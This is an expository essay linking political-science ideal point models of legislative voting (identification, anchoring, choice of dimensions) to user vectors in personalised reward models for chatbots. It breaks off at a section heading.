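# What Ideal Point Models Teach About Locating Individual Users in Learned Value Spaces

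## How a yes-or-no choice can locate a person

Ideal point estimation is a family of statistical methods for inferring people's positions from their choices. A person's ideal point is the position they like best in some space of options. Researchers cannot observe it directly, so they infer it from behaviour, assuming that people mostly pick whichever option is nearer to it. The methods developed through the study of the US Congress, whose members cast thousands of recorded yea-or-nay votes, known as roll calls. Carroll's *Ideal Point Estimation* (2023) traces the methods from Duncan MacRae's 1958 study of the House of Representatives, through the NOMINATE method that Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal introduced in 1985, to later work on judges, the United Nations, survey respondents, campaign donors and Twitter users.

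Developers of AI systems now face much the same problem. Someone who marks one of two chatbot answers as better has also made a recorded binary choice, and a developer who wants the chatbot to suit that person must infer their taste from a few such choices. One common solution is a user vector, a short list of numbers that the system keeps for one user. The numbers are the user's coordinates in a learned value space, which is fitted to many people's choices and contains positions for both the people and the options.

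Political methodologists have spent four decades learning how estimates of such positions go wrong. We can only infer whether their findings apply to chatbot users, and that inference requires the two kinds of data to have the same algebraic form, which they do.

### Two policies or two answers

A roll-call dataset is a table with a row for each legislator, a column for each vote, and a one or a zero in each filled cell. In *The Statistical Analysis of Roll Call Data*, Clinton, Jackman and Rivers (2004) used a table for the 106th House of Representatives (1999 to 2001) with 440 members, 1,073 votes and 444,326 individual decisions, so about 94 per cent of the cells were full. A table of user preferences has the same form, with users in place of legislators, pairs of answers in place of votes, and "I prefer the left-hand answer" in place of "yea", but it is far emptier. In *As you like it*,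 Massimino and Davenport (2018) studied how to locate one new user of a recommender system, and they expected a typical user to compare only a handful of items.

The model that Clinton and his co-authors used starts from distance. Put a legislator at x on a line that runs from left to right. If a bill passes, policy ends up at p. If it fails, policy stays at q. The legislator loses more the farther policy lands from x, and the loss grows with the square of the distance:

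value of yea = −(x − p)² + e₁

value of nay = −(x − q)² + e₂

The errors e₁ and e₂ stand for everything that distance leaves out, such as a promise to a colleague or a careless reading of the bill. The legislator votes yea when yea has the higher value, which happens when

e₂ − e₁ < (x − q)² − (x − p)²

Multiplying out the right-hand side gives

(x² − 2qx + q²) − (x² − 2px + p²) = 2(p − q)x − (p² − q²)

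Both brackets contain x², and the subtraction removes it. What remains is a straight line in x. The cancellation looks like housekeeping, but it decides what kinds of people the model can describe. Now suppose that e₂ − e₁ follows a bell curve (a normal distribution) with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Dividing through by σ yields the standard model:

P(yea) = Φ(βx − α), where β = 2(p − q)/σ and α = (p² − q²)/σ

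Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, so Φ(0) is 0.5, Φ(1) is about 0.84 and Φ(2) about 0.98. With several dimensions, x, p and q become lists of coordinates and βx becomes a weighted sum, but the steps are the same.

The number β, the vote's discrimination, measures how strongly a legislator's position predicts the vote. It shrinks towards zero when the two policies are close together or the errors are large, and a vote with β near zero carries almost no information about legislators' positions. The ratio α/β equals (p + q)/2, the midpoint between the two policies. A legislator at this point, called the cutpoint, is equally likely to vote either way. Clinton and colleagues found that 1,007 of the 1,073 votes in the 106th House discriminated along a single dimension, and that the one-dimensional model classified 89.9 per cent of the individual decisions correctly.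 All but two of the 66 votes that failed to discriminate had lopsided results.

The formula is the two-parameter item response model used in educational testing, where x is a pupil's ability, β the discrimination of an exam question, α its difficulty, and Φ(βx − α) the chance of a correct answer. Test designers mostly care about the questions, because they need to make one exam comparable with another, whereas political scientists care about the people. The model assumes that a pupil with more ability should never do worse on a question, but attitudes need not behave this way. The review *Ideal Point Modeling of Non-cognitive Constructs* recounts how psychologists built what they call dominance models around this assumption.

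For a chatbot user, let p and q be the positions of two answers and x the position of the answer that the user would like best. Canal, Massimino and colleagues (2019), in *Active embedding search via noisy paired comparisons*, had films, music and food in mind rather than chatbots, but their model fits the case exactly. They took the chance of choosing p over q to be a logistic function of

k(2(p − q)·x − (‖p‖² − ‖q‖²))

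where ‖p‖² is the sum of the squared coordinates of p, and k measures how reliable the choice is. Write 1/σ for k and this is βx − α again. The logistic function is an S-shaped curve very close to Φ after rescaling, and the roll-call model turns logistic too if one assumes a different distribution for the errors.

Each choice between two items puts the person on one side of a boundary. *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (2011) describes this boundary as the perpendicular bisector of the line between the items, which separates people nearer to one item from people nearer to the other. Further comparisons add more boundaries, until only a small cell remains. Massimino and Davenport proved that, with randomly drawn pairs and error-free answers, the number of comparisons needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of dimensions divided by the tolerated error. Choosing each pair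 based on earlier answers can require far fewer comparisons, but Canal and colleagues derived a lower bound on the typical error, and in d dimensions this bound takes d further answers to fall by half.

The two settings differ in what the analyst knows about the options. A political scientist doesn't know the coordinates of a bill in advance, so they must estimate α and β from the same votes as the legislators' positions. Even a one-dimensional model of the 105th Senate, with 100 members and 534 votes, therefore has 1,168 unknowns, one for each senator and two for each vote. Massimino, Davenport and Canal took the items' positions as given and estimated only the newcomer's position.

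### Three people and two comparisons

Suppose the space has one dimension, running from blunt answers on the left to heavily hedged answers on the right. Ines has her ideal point at −1, Tomas at 0.5 and Ruth at 2. Comparison A offers a blunt answer at −1 and a moderately hedged one at 1. Comparison B offers the answer at 1 and a more heavily hedged one at 2. With σ = 2 in both, A has β = 2, α = 0 and a cutpoint at 0, while B has β = 1, α = 1.5 and a cutpoint at 1.5. A discriminates twice as strongly because its answers are twice as far apart.

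| Person | True ideal point | Chance of picking the more hedged answer in A | Chance of picking the more hedged answer in B | Likeliest choices (A, B) | Position inferred from those choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | −1 | 2% | 1% | blunter, blunter | −0.55 |
| Tomas | 0.5 | 84% | 16% | more hedged, blunter | 0.43 |
| Ruth | 2 | over 99% | 69% | more hedged, more hedged | 1.12 |

Two questions are enough to put three people in the right order, but they recover the distances between them less accurately. If Ruth picks the more hedged answer both times, her choices alone set no upper limit on x, since any larger value fits them better still. To get a finite number, the analyst has to add an assumption about the population, usually that ideal points follow a standard bell curve around zero. The last column gives the most probable position under that assumption. For Ruth it is 1.12,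 well short of 2. This pull towards the average is called shrinkage, and it is strongest for people who have answered few questions.

A user might pick the blunter answer in A and the more hedged one in B. No position on the line makes that combination likely. The best fit is near x = 0.1, where the combination has a probability of about 3 per cent, and the bell-curve assumption moves the estimate to 0.08. Perhaps this user judged accuracy and ignored hedging. The stored coordinate is still 0.08, which doesn't distinguish this user from someone who wants a moderate amount of hedging.

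### Rating one answer is a different measurement

When β is positive, P(yea) rises steadily as x moves to the right, which statisticians call a monotone response. Ruth is more likely than Tomas to choose the more hedged answer in B, and a person at 10 would be more likely still, even though that person would find both answers far too blunt. This is because only the difference between the two losses counts, and it keeps growing. In *Ends Against the Middle*, Duck-Mayr and Montgomery (2023) argue that scaling methods assume a monotone response too readily, because people at opposite extremes sometimes respond alike for conflicting reasons. They argue that the assumption so often escapes notice because, given the cancellation above, people with a single favourite position and a loss like the quadratic one do respond monotonically when they choose between exactly two options. NOMINATE is a partial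 exception because its bell-shaped value curve flattens out far from the ideal point, which permits limited departures from a monotone response.

When a user gives a single answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, they compare it with a private standard c rather than with a second answer. They approve when c − (x − p)² plus an error exceeds zero, so the x² term does not cancel as it does when two answers are compared. If the answer is at p = 0.5, the standard is c = 1 and the errors have standard deviation 1, the chance of a thumbs-up is Φ(1 − (x − 0.5)²). That is 84 per cent for Tomas and 11 per cent each for Ines and Ruth. Ines finds the answer too hedged and Ruth finds it too blunt, but a thumbs-down from either is recorded the same way.

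Survey researchers know that people with opposite views can reject the same statement. Liu and Chalmers (2018), in *Fitting item response unfolding models to Likert-scale data using mirt in R*, give the example "I think capital punishment is necessary but I wish it were not". Firm supporters disagree "from above" because they have no such regret, and firm opponents disagree "from below" because they don't think it is necessary. Whether this problem arises depends on the statement's position on the scale. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery contrast a statement that current immigration enforcement is fine, which both liberals and conservatives may reject, with a demand that all undocumented immigrants return to their home countries. Almost nobody holds a position more extreme than that demand, so agreement rises from left to right and the ordinary model causes no problems.

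The psychologist Clyde Coombs worked out the underlying idea in "Psychological Scaling without a Unit of Measurement" (1950). If the options are printed along a strip of paper and the strip is folded at a person's ideal point, the order of the options from the fold outwards is that person's ranking. Ines, with the fold at −1, ranks the three answers from the comparisons as −1, 1, 2. Ruth ranks them 2, 1, −1. Tomas puts the answer at 1 first and has the other two tied. The analyst sees only the folded rankings, which Coombs called I scales, and must unfold them to recover the common line, the J scale. The main difficulty, according to Hettmansperger and Thomas (2025) in *Estimation of J Scales for Unidimensional Unfolding*, is that one ranking is compatible with more than one line. Models in which approval peaks near the ideal point and falls off on both sides are still called unfolding models.

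A choice between two buttons may still need a model with more than two positions. Lei and Rodriguez (2023), in *A Novel Class of Unfolding Models for Binary Preference Data*, give every roll call one yea position and two nay positions, one on either side of it. One nay position is the status quo, and the other is a more ambitious policy that some legislators would rather hold out for. The standard Φ model is the special case in which this second nay position is infinitely far away and nobody holds out. When some legislators do hold out, they vote with the opposite extreme against the middle. *Logit unfolding choice models for binary data* (2024) points out that monotone models then often give centrist scores to legislators whom most political analysts consider extreme. A chatbot user who dislikes both answers but has to click one may create a similar difficulty, though this is an inference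 from legislatures and needs to be tested on users.

Although the response is monotone in x, the ideal point model does not imply that people want ever more of a feature. Ruth, at 2, prefers an answer at 2 to an answer at 5. Many recommender systems instead use a low-rank model, which describes every user as a mix of a few shared components and scores an item by multiplying the user's weights with the item's features. Under this model, a user who likes some hedging likes unlimited hedging. Massimino and Davenport draw this contrast and add that the ideal point model can reproduce the low-rank one if all points lie on a sphere. On a sphere around the origin, ‖p‖² equals ‖q‖², so the threshold term disappears and only 2(p − q)·x is left.

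### From one shared score to a vector for each user

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number that estimates how well people will like the answer. Developers often build one by replacing a language model's output layer with a layer that produces a score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) illustrates the training data with an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many language models. Asked who the South African president is, one model answered Jacob Zuma. Another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking recent sources, and the participant preferred that answer. Training adjusts the scores so that the difference between two answers' scores, fed into the logistic function, predicts such choices. Developers then tune the language model to produce answers that score well.

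That formula has no term for the person who chose. Everybody shares one score for each answer, so disagreement between people counts as noise. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) gives an example in which 60 per cent of annotators prefer direct responses and 40 per cent prefer nuanced caveats. Under the logistic formula, that split implies a gap of about 0.4 between the two scores. The gap would be the same if every annotator were torn and chose directness six times out of ten, so the scores cannot distinguish a divided population from an undecided one. Gârbacea writes that such training serves an "average user". If anything, that description is too generous, because tuning in this example pushes towards directness for everyone rather than towards a compromise between the two groups.

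The remedy is to put x back into the formula, which can now be done in many ways. Gârbacea's survey covers user vectors that change as a person's history grows, small sets of model parameters for each user, reward models that combine a shared part with a personal part, and prompts that contain the user's past preferences. It also cites gains of 15 to 30 per cent over non-personalised baselines on LaMP, a benchmark for personalisation, though it is openly an advocacy paper and one benchmark is limited evidence. Many of these methods use a small space because each user provides little data. Liu and colleagues report that a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model represents each prompt and answer with 4,096 numbers, and no user will make enough comparisons to estimate 4,096 personal weights. It is more realistic to estimate a few coordinates in a space already shaped by other people's choices.

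In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) reviewed 70 works available by mid-October 2026, including PAL, an ideal point model for AI users. They warn that a hidden component that predicts comparisons well need not correspond to a stable value or a real community. Political scientists have had the same argument about the dimensions in their own models. In *Operationalizing Legislative Bodies*, Luque and Sosa (2022) report that some researchers interpret a dimension by looking at which votes separate legislators along it, while others deny that a statistical dimension has to match the content of the bills.

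### Four questions for every case

The standard formula leaves open some questions that must be settled in each of the nine cases. One is how to fix the scale. Adding 3 to every ideal point and every policy leaves all the distances unchanged, so votes can't reveal where zero is. The modeler has to set the scale, for instance by placing Senator Kennedy at −1 and Senator Helms at +1. Another question is how many dimensions to allow. A single line from blunt to hedged can't represent how much a user cares about accuracy, but each added dimension requires another number for every person and every item.

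Some users fit the scale badly, like the user at 0.08 whose choices followed some other logic. Misplacing a legislator mostly harms scholars and readers of the rankings, but a misplaced chatbot user receives answers meant for someone else's taste and may have no way of finding out why. Good average accuracy does little to prevent this. Wu and Bodhwani construct a case with two equally large groups, one of which chooses option A 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent. A model that swaps the two groups' preferences still predicts the overall figure of 50 per cent perfectly.

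## Kennedy at −1 and Helms at +1: fixing the scale

A statistical model is identified when the data allow only one set of values for its unknowns. The roll-call model fails this test until somebody fixes the scale by hand, and collecting more votes doesn't help. To see why, write m for the cutpoint α/β, so that βx − α becomes β(x − m). Now double every ideal point and add 3, do the same to every cutpoint, and halve every discrimination:

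x* = 2x + 3, m* = 2m + 3, β* = β/2

β*(x* − m*) = (β/2)(2x + 3 − 2m − 3) = β(x − m)

The threes cancel and the 2 cancels against the half, so every predicted probability stays the same. Multiplying x, m and β by −1 also leaves the predictions unchanged. The table applies both changes to Ines, Tomas and Ruth and their two comparisons.

| | Original scale | Doubled and shifted | Mirrored |
|---|---|---|---|
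| Ines | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tomas | 0.5 | 4 | −0.5 |
| Ruth | 2 | 7 | −2 |
| Comparison A: cutpoint, discrimination | 0, 2 | 3, 1 | 0, −2 |
| Comparison B: cutpoint, discrimination | 1.5, 1 | 6, 0.5 | −1.5, −1 |
| Tomas's chance of picking the more hedged answer in A | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| Ruth's chance of picking the more hedged answer in B | 69% | 69% | 69% |

The stretching doubles every distance, so the squared distances that drive the choice become four times as large. If the errors also become four times as large, with a standard deviation of 8 instead of 2, each choice comes out as before. Nobody observes the errors, so we can't distinguish the stretched scale from the original with any dataset. Clinton and colleagues compare the problem to temperature, where a guess about tomorrow's weather is hard to put into numbers until people agree on Fahrenheit or centigrade.

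### Two senators or one average

On a single line, two restrictions set the origin and the unit. Clinton and colleagues suggest placing Kennedy, a liberal Democrat, at −1 and Helms, a conservative Republican, at +1. The votes then determine everyone else's position. If we put Ines at −1 and Ruth at +1, Tomas is at 0 whichever column of the table we start from.

They also suggest requiring the ideal points to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, as they did for the 106th House. This rule puts Ines at −1.22, Tomas at 0 and Ruth at 1.22, but applied to the mirrored column it puts Ines at 1.22 and Ruth at −1.22, so left and right are still interchangeable. Statisticians call this local identification, meaning that no small change in the positions fits equally well but a distant mirror image does. This is easy to fix with legislators, since anyone can see which end the Democrats are at.

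A Bayesian analysis combines the votes with a prior, which is the analyst's assumption about the unknowns before seeing the data. In *Multidimensional Analysis of Roll Call Data via Bayesian Simulation* (2001), Jackman gave every senator the same standard bell curve as a prior. This fixes the origin and the unit but again does not rule out the mirror image, so he started the computation with Democrats on the left. In comments under Gelman's blog post *Ideal point models*, Jackman warned that priors don't really "solve" identification problems, because the votes contain no information about the scale with or without a prior. Gelman agreed that identification matters to Bayesians, who need to know which part of a model their information comes from.

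Changing a scale's origin or unit only relabels positions, but limiting its range can hide real differences among the most extreme legislators. NOMINATE confines legislators to the range from −1 to +1, or to a circle of radius 1 in two dimensions. Potthoff (2018), in *Estimating Ideal Points from Roll-Call Data*, cites an analysis of 99 roll calls in which 15 of 101 senators were bunched at the two ends.

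In *Practical Issues in Implementing and Understanding Bayesian Ideal Point Estimation*, Bafumi, Gelman and colleagues (2005) recommend estimating the model on whatever scale the computation produces and converting the results afterwards. The conversion subtracts the mean of the people's positions from each position and divides the result by their standard deviation. The cutpoints must be converted with the same mean and standard deviation, because standardising people and items separately would change the predictions. In their analysis of Supreme Court justices, the converted estimates converged sooner than the raw ones.

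To tell left from right, they advise restricting the position of someone whose side is beyond doubt, such as the very conservative Antonin Scalia or the very liberal William Douglas. A centrist such as Sandra Day O'Connor would be a poor choice because her position is close to zero in both mirror images, so forcing it to be positive wouldn't cleanly select one of them. For 29 justices who served between 1954 and 2000, they instead required that appointees of Republican presidents be more conservative on average, then checked whether the estimated gap was clearly different from zero. It was about 0.4, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.1 to 0.7, so the restriction was reasonable, though restricting Scalia or Douglas might have separated the two sides more sharply.

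### Turning the axes

Clinton and colleagues show that in a space with d dimensions, multiplying all the ideal points by any invertible d × d matrix, and all the discriminations by its inverse, does not change the probability of any vote. Such a matrix can rotate the axes, stretch one of them or tilt them towards each other. It has d² entries, and the choice of origin adds d more free numbers, for a total of d(d + 1).

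Douglas Rivers, one of the three co-authors, had shown in 2003 that identification requires this many independent restrictions. Each fixed legislator supplies d of them, so d + 1 legislators are enough: two on a line, three in a plane and four in three dimensions. The three in a plane must not lie on one straight line, or the plane could still stretch perpendicular to that line.

Rotation is the least intuitive of these changes. Suppose the chatbot users also differ on a second dimension, from informal to formal, with Tomas at (0.5, −2) and Ruth at (2, 1). Ruth is higher on the first axis, which measures hedging. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees changes the first coordinates to 1.77 for Tomas and 0.71 for Ruth. This reverses their order, but the two are still 3.35 apart and every prediction is the same. The new first axis combines a preference for hedging with a preference for informality.

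Researchers often don't know enough to fix three senators in a plane, since they may not know what the second dimension is about, let alone where each senator stands on it. Jackman therefore used votes as anchors. In his data for the 105th Senate (1997 to 1998), 40 of 486 roll calls did not discriminate between senators on the main left-right dimension. Five of these took place on 30 April 1998, and four of the five concerned the admission of Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic to NATO. He picked two of the four: a proposal to wait until the three countries had joined the European Union, and final passage, which succeeded 80 to 19.

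For both votes, Jackman's prior held the discrimination on the first dimension very close to zero. On the second dimension, it centred the discrimination on −4 for the delay and +4 for final passage. The near-zero values stop the axes from rotating by making the second axis line up with the NATO votes, and the signs determine which end of that axis means support for expansion. His earlier attempts, which lacked these priors, had produced a mix of overlapping solutions. He constrained only 4 of the 972 discriminations and let the other votes determine the rest of the second dimension's meaning. Trade votes dominated it, but it also included votes on a tax exemption for ethanol and on senators' own pay.

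Without such anchors, Jackman's original priors permit rotation by any angle in two dimensions, because a round bell curve looks the same from every direction. His count of eight equivalent solutions is therefore too low, since it includes only flips of either axis and swaps of the two. Shin, Lim and Park (2025), in *ℓ1-based Bayesian Ideal Point Model for Multidimensional Politics*, describe the possible rotations as infinite and write that the social sciences still lack a principled way to identify positions in several dimensions.

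### Are the anchors arbitrary?

Potthoff objects that choosing two NATO votes as anchors is subjective and that other pairs give different results. He considers non-identification the most serious flaw of both NOMINATE and the Bayesian method in two or more dimensions, though he sees no such problem in one. For NOMINATE, he gives a formula that turns any two-dimensional solution into infinitely many others that fit the votes equally well. A legislator's rank on either axis can differ between these solutions.

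Jackman reports that anchoring only one of the two NATO votes gives almost the same results. This is weak evidence against the objection, because the two votes were near mirror images. A harder test would anchor the second dimension on a different issue, such as ethanol, and measure how far the senators' estimated positions moved.

Still, Potthoff's proof casts doubt on the individual coordinates more than on the map as a whole. NOMINATE weights the second dimension when it measures distance, and once the coordinates include that weight, his formula is an ordinary rotation, although he describes the problem as going beyond location, scale and orientation. Senators who were close together remain so, but the rotation changes any ranking by second-dimension score and the results of any study that uses those scores on their own to explain something else.

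Potthoff's own remedy is principal components analysis, which draws the first axis in the direction where the legislators' votes vary most, and the second at right angles to it, where the remaining variation is greatest. The solution is unique except for which end of each axis is positive, and adding a second dimension leaves the scores on the first unchanged. But this rule is also a convention. The direction of greatest variation need not match any issue that a legislator would recognise, and a different set of votes would shift it.

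Shin and colleagues change the measure of distance instead. They replace the usual straight-line distance with ℓ1 distance, which adds up the differences on each axis. The point (1, 0) is at ℓ1 distance 1 from the origin, but a 45-degree rotation moves it to (0.71, 0.71), at distance 1.41. Rotations therefore change the model's predictions, and the only remaining ambiguities are flips and swaps of the axes. In simulations, the method recovered the positions that the researchers had set. It relies on the assumption that people judge each issue separately and add up their dissatisfaction, which may or may not be true of a given legislature.

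### Stored vectors and retrained models

Low-rank reward models have the same freedom. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) write the shared components as the columns of a matrix V and a user's own weights as w. Replacing V with VR and w with R⁻¹w leaves every score unchanged, which is the same transformation as in the 2004 roll-call article. A single column of V therefore has no meaning of its own, because the choice of R can give it any degree of similarity to a concept such as helpfulness without changing any prediction.

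A developer who only wants to predict choices can ignore all this, but it becomes a problem when someone reads a user's third coordinate as, say, a taste for caution, or compares the coordinates of two users from separately trained models. Reusing a stored vector after retraining is riskier still. Suppose the system has stored Ruth's position as 2, and the retrained model happens to use the doubled and shifted scale from the table. Her stored 2 now lies to the left of both cutpoints. Her predicted chance of choosing the more hedged answer drops from over 99 per cent to 16 per cent in comparison A, and from 69 to 2 per cent in B. Ruth's taste hasn't changed, and the new model is as accurate as the old one for anyone whose position it has estimated itself. This example follows from the algebra and was not observed in a deployed system.

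If some users appear in both training runs, the developer can use them as anchors to work out the transformation between the two spaces, then apply it to all the stored vectors. By Rivers's count, an eight-dimensional ideal point space has 72 free numbers, so this takes at least nine shared users, and more in practice because every estimated position contains error. The minimum is eight for a low-rank model, whose origin is fixed because weights of zero mean indifference. Comparisons whose parameters stay fixed across both runs can also serve as anchors. A developer who has kept each user's original choices can instead estimate the positions again in the new space.

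Eldagla and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by interpreting only the product Vw, which R cannot change. But their data determined even this product only loosely. They split 941 users from Community Alignment, a preference dataset from five countries, into two halves and estimated the direction in V that each half shared. The cosine between the two directions was only 0.37, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Yet the scores from the two directions had a correlation of 0.92 on new comparisons, and their accuracy differed by 0.2 percentage points. The choice of R cannot explain why such different directions gave such similar results. A more likely explanation is that, when 4,096 numbers represent each answer, many directions rank the available answers in nearly the same way.

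The disagreement between datasets was larger. The shared directions from PRISM and Community Alignment had a cosine of 0.03 and a score correlation of 0.61. On Community Alignment's comparisons, the PRISM direction was right 59.8 per cent of the time, compared with 63.6 per cent for the reward model before any adaptation and 70.5 per cent for the direction fitted to Community Alignment. Some of that loss may reflect real differences between the two groups of participants. Both tests concern a direction shared by a whole population, so the argument about an individual's stored weights still depends on the algebra.

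Naming a direction adds another source of error. Eldagla and colleagues built a vector for each concept from pairs of texts that a language model wrote to differ in that concept. When they gave two language models identical instructions, the resulting vectors for "repetition" were somewhat more than a right angle apart (cosine −0.25). The average cosine across six concepts was 0.67. The direction given a label such as "likes confident answers" may therefore depend on which model wrote the examples.

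Reward models can also use anchors much like Kennedy and Helms. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) give each answer an average score r and a spread s, which represents how much people disagree about it. Comparisons alone do not fix the scale, because adding a constant to every r, or multiplying every r and s by the same positive number, leaves the predictions unchanged. They therefore add two labels that record whether an answer exceeds a low threshold and a high one. With thresholds at −1 and +1, an answer that passes the low one 98 per cent of the time and the high one half the time must have r = 1 and s = 1. In a simulation, the model trained with these labels recovered both r and s, while models trained only on comparisons did not. In the experiments on real data, the labels came from other reward models or from language models acting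 as judges, so replacing the judge may also change the scale.

Anchors cannot supply a dimension on which the users don't differ. In *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, Kang (2026) proves that, for low-rank reward models, a simple learning method's total loss stays bounded however long it runs if the users' weights together cover every direction in the components that could change which answer is best for somebody. Otherwise, the loss keeps growing for every method in a broad class. The proof assumes a fixed set of users and a clear gap between each user's best answer and the next best. Jackman had a related difficulty with the 105th Senate, where senators differed so little on anything but the main dimension that the votes barely determined a second.

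## The US Congress: deciding how many dimensions there are

Adding a dimension to an ideal point model almost always improves its fit to the votes used to estimate it. A model with one fewer dimension than there are legislators can reproduce every vote, including the accidental ones. Researchers therefore can't determine how many dimensions a legislature has from good fit alone, and must decide how much improvement justifies adding another. For the US Congress, most have settled on one or two, largely because of work by Poole and Rosenthal.

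### One and a half dimensions

Poole and Rosenthal (1990), in *Patterns of Congressional Voting*, fitted NOMINATE to almost every roll call from 1789 to 1985, a total of 70,234 votes and more than 10.4 million individual decisions. One dimension accounted for about 80 per cent of the decisions, and a second added about three percentage points. In the Senate, a third dimension added one more point but required 77,479 extra parameters. Poole and Rosenthal summed up the result as one and a half dimensions.

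The 80 per cent is less impressive than it sounds, because guessing that every House member votes with the majority is right about 67 per cent of the time. Poole and Rosenthal therefore tested each dimension on its own. Averaged over 99 Houses, the first dimension classified 84.3 per cent of decisions correctly and the second 70.8 per cent, only about four points better than guessing the majority.

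The second dimension mattered mainly in certain periods. To find them, Poole and Rosenthal sorted House votes into six policy areas and looked for areas that met two conditions. Two dimensions had to remove at least half of the majority guess's errors, and the second dimension had to raise the share removed by at least ten percentage points. Nearly every House from 1939 to 1970 had such an area, most often civil liberties. The Senate's final vote on the 1964 Civil Rights Act, for example, divided South from North and lay almost entirely along the second dimension. From 1971 to 1985 only one case met the test. *About the project*, a page on Voteview, the website that now publishes the scores, describes the first dimension as liberal against conservative and links the second to splits within the parties over slavery, currency, nativism, civil rights and lifestyle issues.

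Poole and Rosenthal tried up to 50 dimensions for three Houses. In 1981–82, one dimension correctly classified 84.1 per cent of decisions, and anything beyond a second added almost nothing. In 1957–58, one dimension classified 78.0 per cent, and the second helped a good deal. In 1851–52, as the Whig party was collapsing over slavery, one dimension classified only 70.2 per cent, and four classified no more than 78 per cent. They concluded that voting was either low-dimensional or, in spatial terms, chaotic.

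Poole and Rosenthal also addressed Koford's objection that a single dimension will classify votes fairly well even when the true space has more, since it has some success with any vote that isn't at right angles to it. They calculated that if legislators were spread evenly over a disc and made errors as often as in their own two-dimensional model, a single dimension would correctly classify 69.4 per cent of decisions, well short of the 80 per cent they had found. They then split the votes of the 1977–78 House by policy area and scaled each area separately. If the areas were separate dimensions, two members who were close on welfare could be far apart on economic management. The distances between members correlated at around 0.9 across most areas, and at 0.7 to 0.8 between foreign and defence policy and the rest.

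More recent Congresses fit a single line even better, as the 89.9 per cent for the 106th House showed. Clinton and colleagues counted a roll call as discriminating if the 90 per cent interval for its β excluded zero, and 1,007 of that House's 1,073 roll calls passed this test. Passing means that position on the line helps to predict the vote, but a second dimension might also help.

### What a second dimension costs

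The model of Clinton and colleagues has nd + m(d + 1) parameters for n legislators, m votes and d dimensions. Each legislator has d coordinates, and each vote has d discriminations and one threshold. For the 105th Senate, that gives 1,168 parameters in one dimension, 1,802 in two and 2,436 in three. Each further dimension adds 634 parameters, regardless of how much of the voting it explains.

*Scaling Roll Call Votes with wnominate in R*, by Poole, Lewis and colleagues, shows what those parameters can add, using an example of 102 members and 519 votes from the 90th Senate (1967–69).

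| Measure of fit | One dimension | Two dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions classified correctly | 80.45% | 84.28% |
| Aggregate proportional reduction in error | 0.349 | 0.476 |
| Geometric mean probability | 0.659 | 0.706 |

Adding the second dimension improves classification by less than four percentage points. The gain looks larger in the second row, which compares the model's errors with those made by always guessing the majority side. The figures imply that this guess was wrong 30 per cent of the time. One dimension removed 35 per cent of those errors, and two removed 48 per cent.

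The geometric mean probability is a kind of average of the probabilities the model gave to the votes senators actually cast. Unlike the other two measures, it penalises confident mistakes more than narrow ones. Poole and Rosenthal give the example of the vote on the conservative judge Robert Bork's nomination to the Supreme Court. A vote for Bork by the liberal Edward Kennedy would have been a worse error for the model than one by Sam Nunn, a Democrat much nearer the dividing line.

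A scree plot is a quicker check. It shows how much of the variation in the votes each axis captures, from most to least, and the analyst looks for the bend where the curve flattens. For the 90th Senate, the bend comes after the second axis. Many curves have no clear bend, though, so two analysts can choose different numbers of dimensions from the same plot.

Information criteria replace this judgement with a formula. They start from −2 times the log-likelihood, which falls as the fit improves, and add a penalty for complexity. For each parameter, the Akaike criterion (AIC) adds 2 and the Bayesian criterion (BIC) adds the logarithm of the number of observations. Researchers then choose the model with the lowest total.

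In a rough calculation for the 90th Senate, the choice of penalty determines whether a second dimension is worth adding. The second dimension raises the geometric mean probability from 0.659 to 0.706 over 46,440 decisions, which lowers the first term of both AIC and BIC by about 6,400. By the formula of Clinton and colleagues, it also adds 102 + 519 = 621 parameters. The AIC penalty for these is 1,242, so the two-dimensional model scores much better. The BIC penalty is about 6,670, so the two-dimensional model scores slightly worse, even though civil rights was splitting the Democrats in those years. This example supports Aldrich, Montgomery and Sparks (2014), who call the size of such penalties arbitrary in *Polarization and Ideology*.

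### Six models of the Korean Assembly

Lee, Kim and Jin (2026), in *Issue-Specific Polarization and Cohesion in a Multi-Party Legislature*, found the same disagreement in the 17th National Assembly of South Korea (2004–08), which had several parties. Their model places legislators and bills in one space, and the closer a legislator is to a bill, the more likely a yea vote. They fitted it with one to six dimensions and compared BIC with two other criteria, DIC and WAIC, which are designed for Bayesian models. Lower is better in every column.

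| Dimensions | BIC | DIC | WAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56,845 | 37,913 | 39,483 |
| 2 | 62,896 | 34,504 | 36,680 |
| 3 | 71,284 | 33,432 | 36,454 |
| 4 | 79,889 | 32,577 | 36,203 |
| 5 | 88,506 | 31,734 | 35,925 |
| 6 | 97,144 | 30,912 | 35,731 |

BIC is lowest at one dimension, while DIC and WAIC are still falling at six. The gap between BIC and DIC widens by 9,460 with each added dimension, so they differ only in how heavily they penalise each dimension, not in how well they rate the fit.

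Lee and colleagues chose two dimensions because DIC and WAIC both improved most between one and two. WAIC fell by 2,802 at that step and by less than 280 at each later one. This is the rule used with scree plots and could be criticised in the same way, but they also had better evidence. Their findings about particular issues were similar with two to six dimensions but different with one. Two standard one-dimensional methods also gave conflicting results. NOMINATE put the small, social democratic Democratic Labor Party on the far left and the governing Uri Party near the centre, while a Bayesian item response model put Uri farthest left and moved the Labor members to the right. If two reasonable methods give different answers about which party is farther left, one dimension is probably too few, regardless of how many BIC favours.

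### Hiding answers and switching dimensions off

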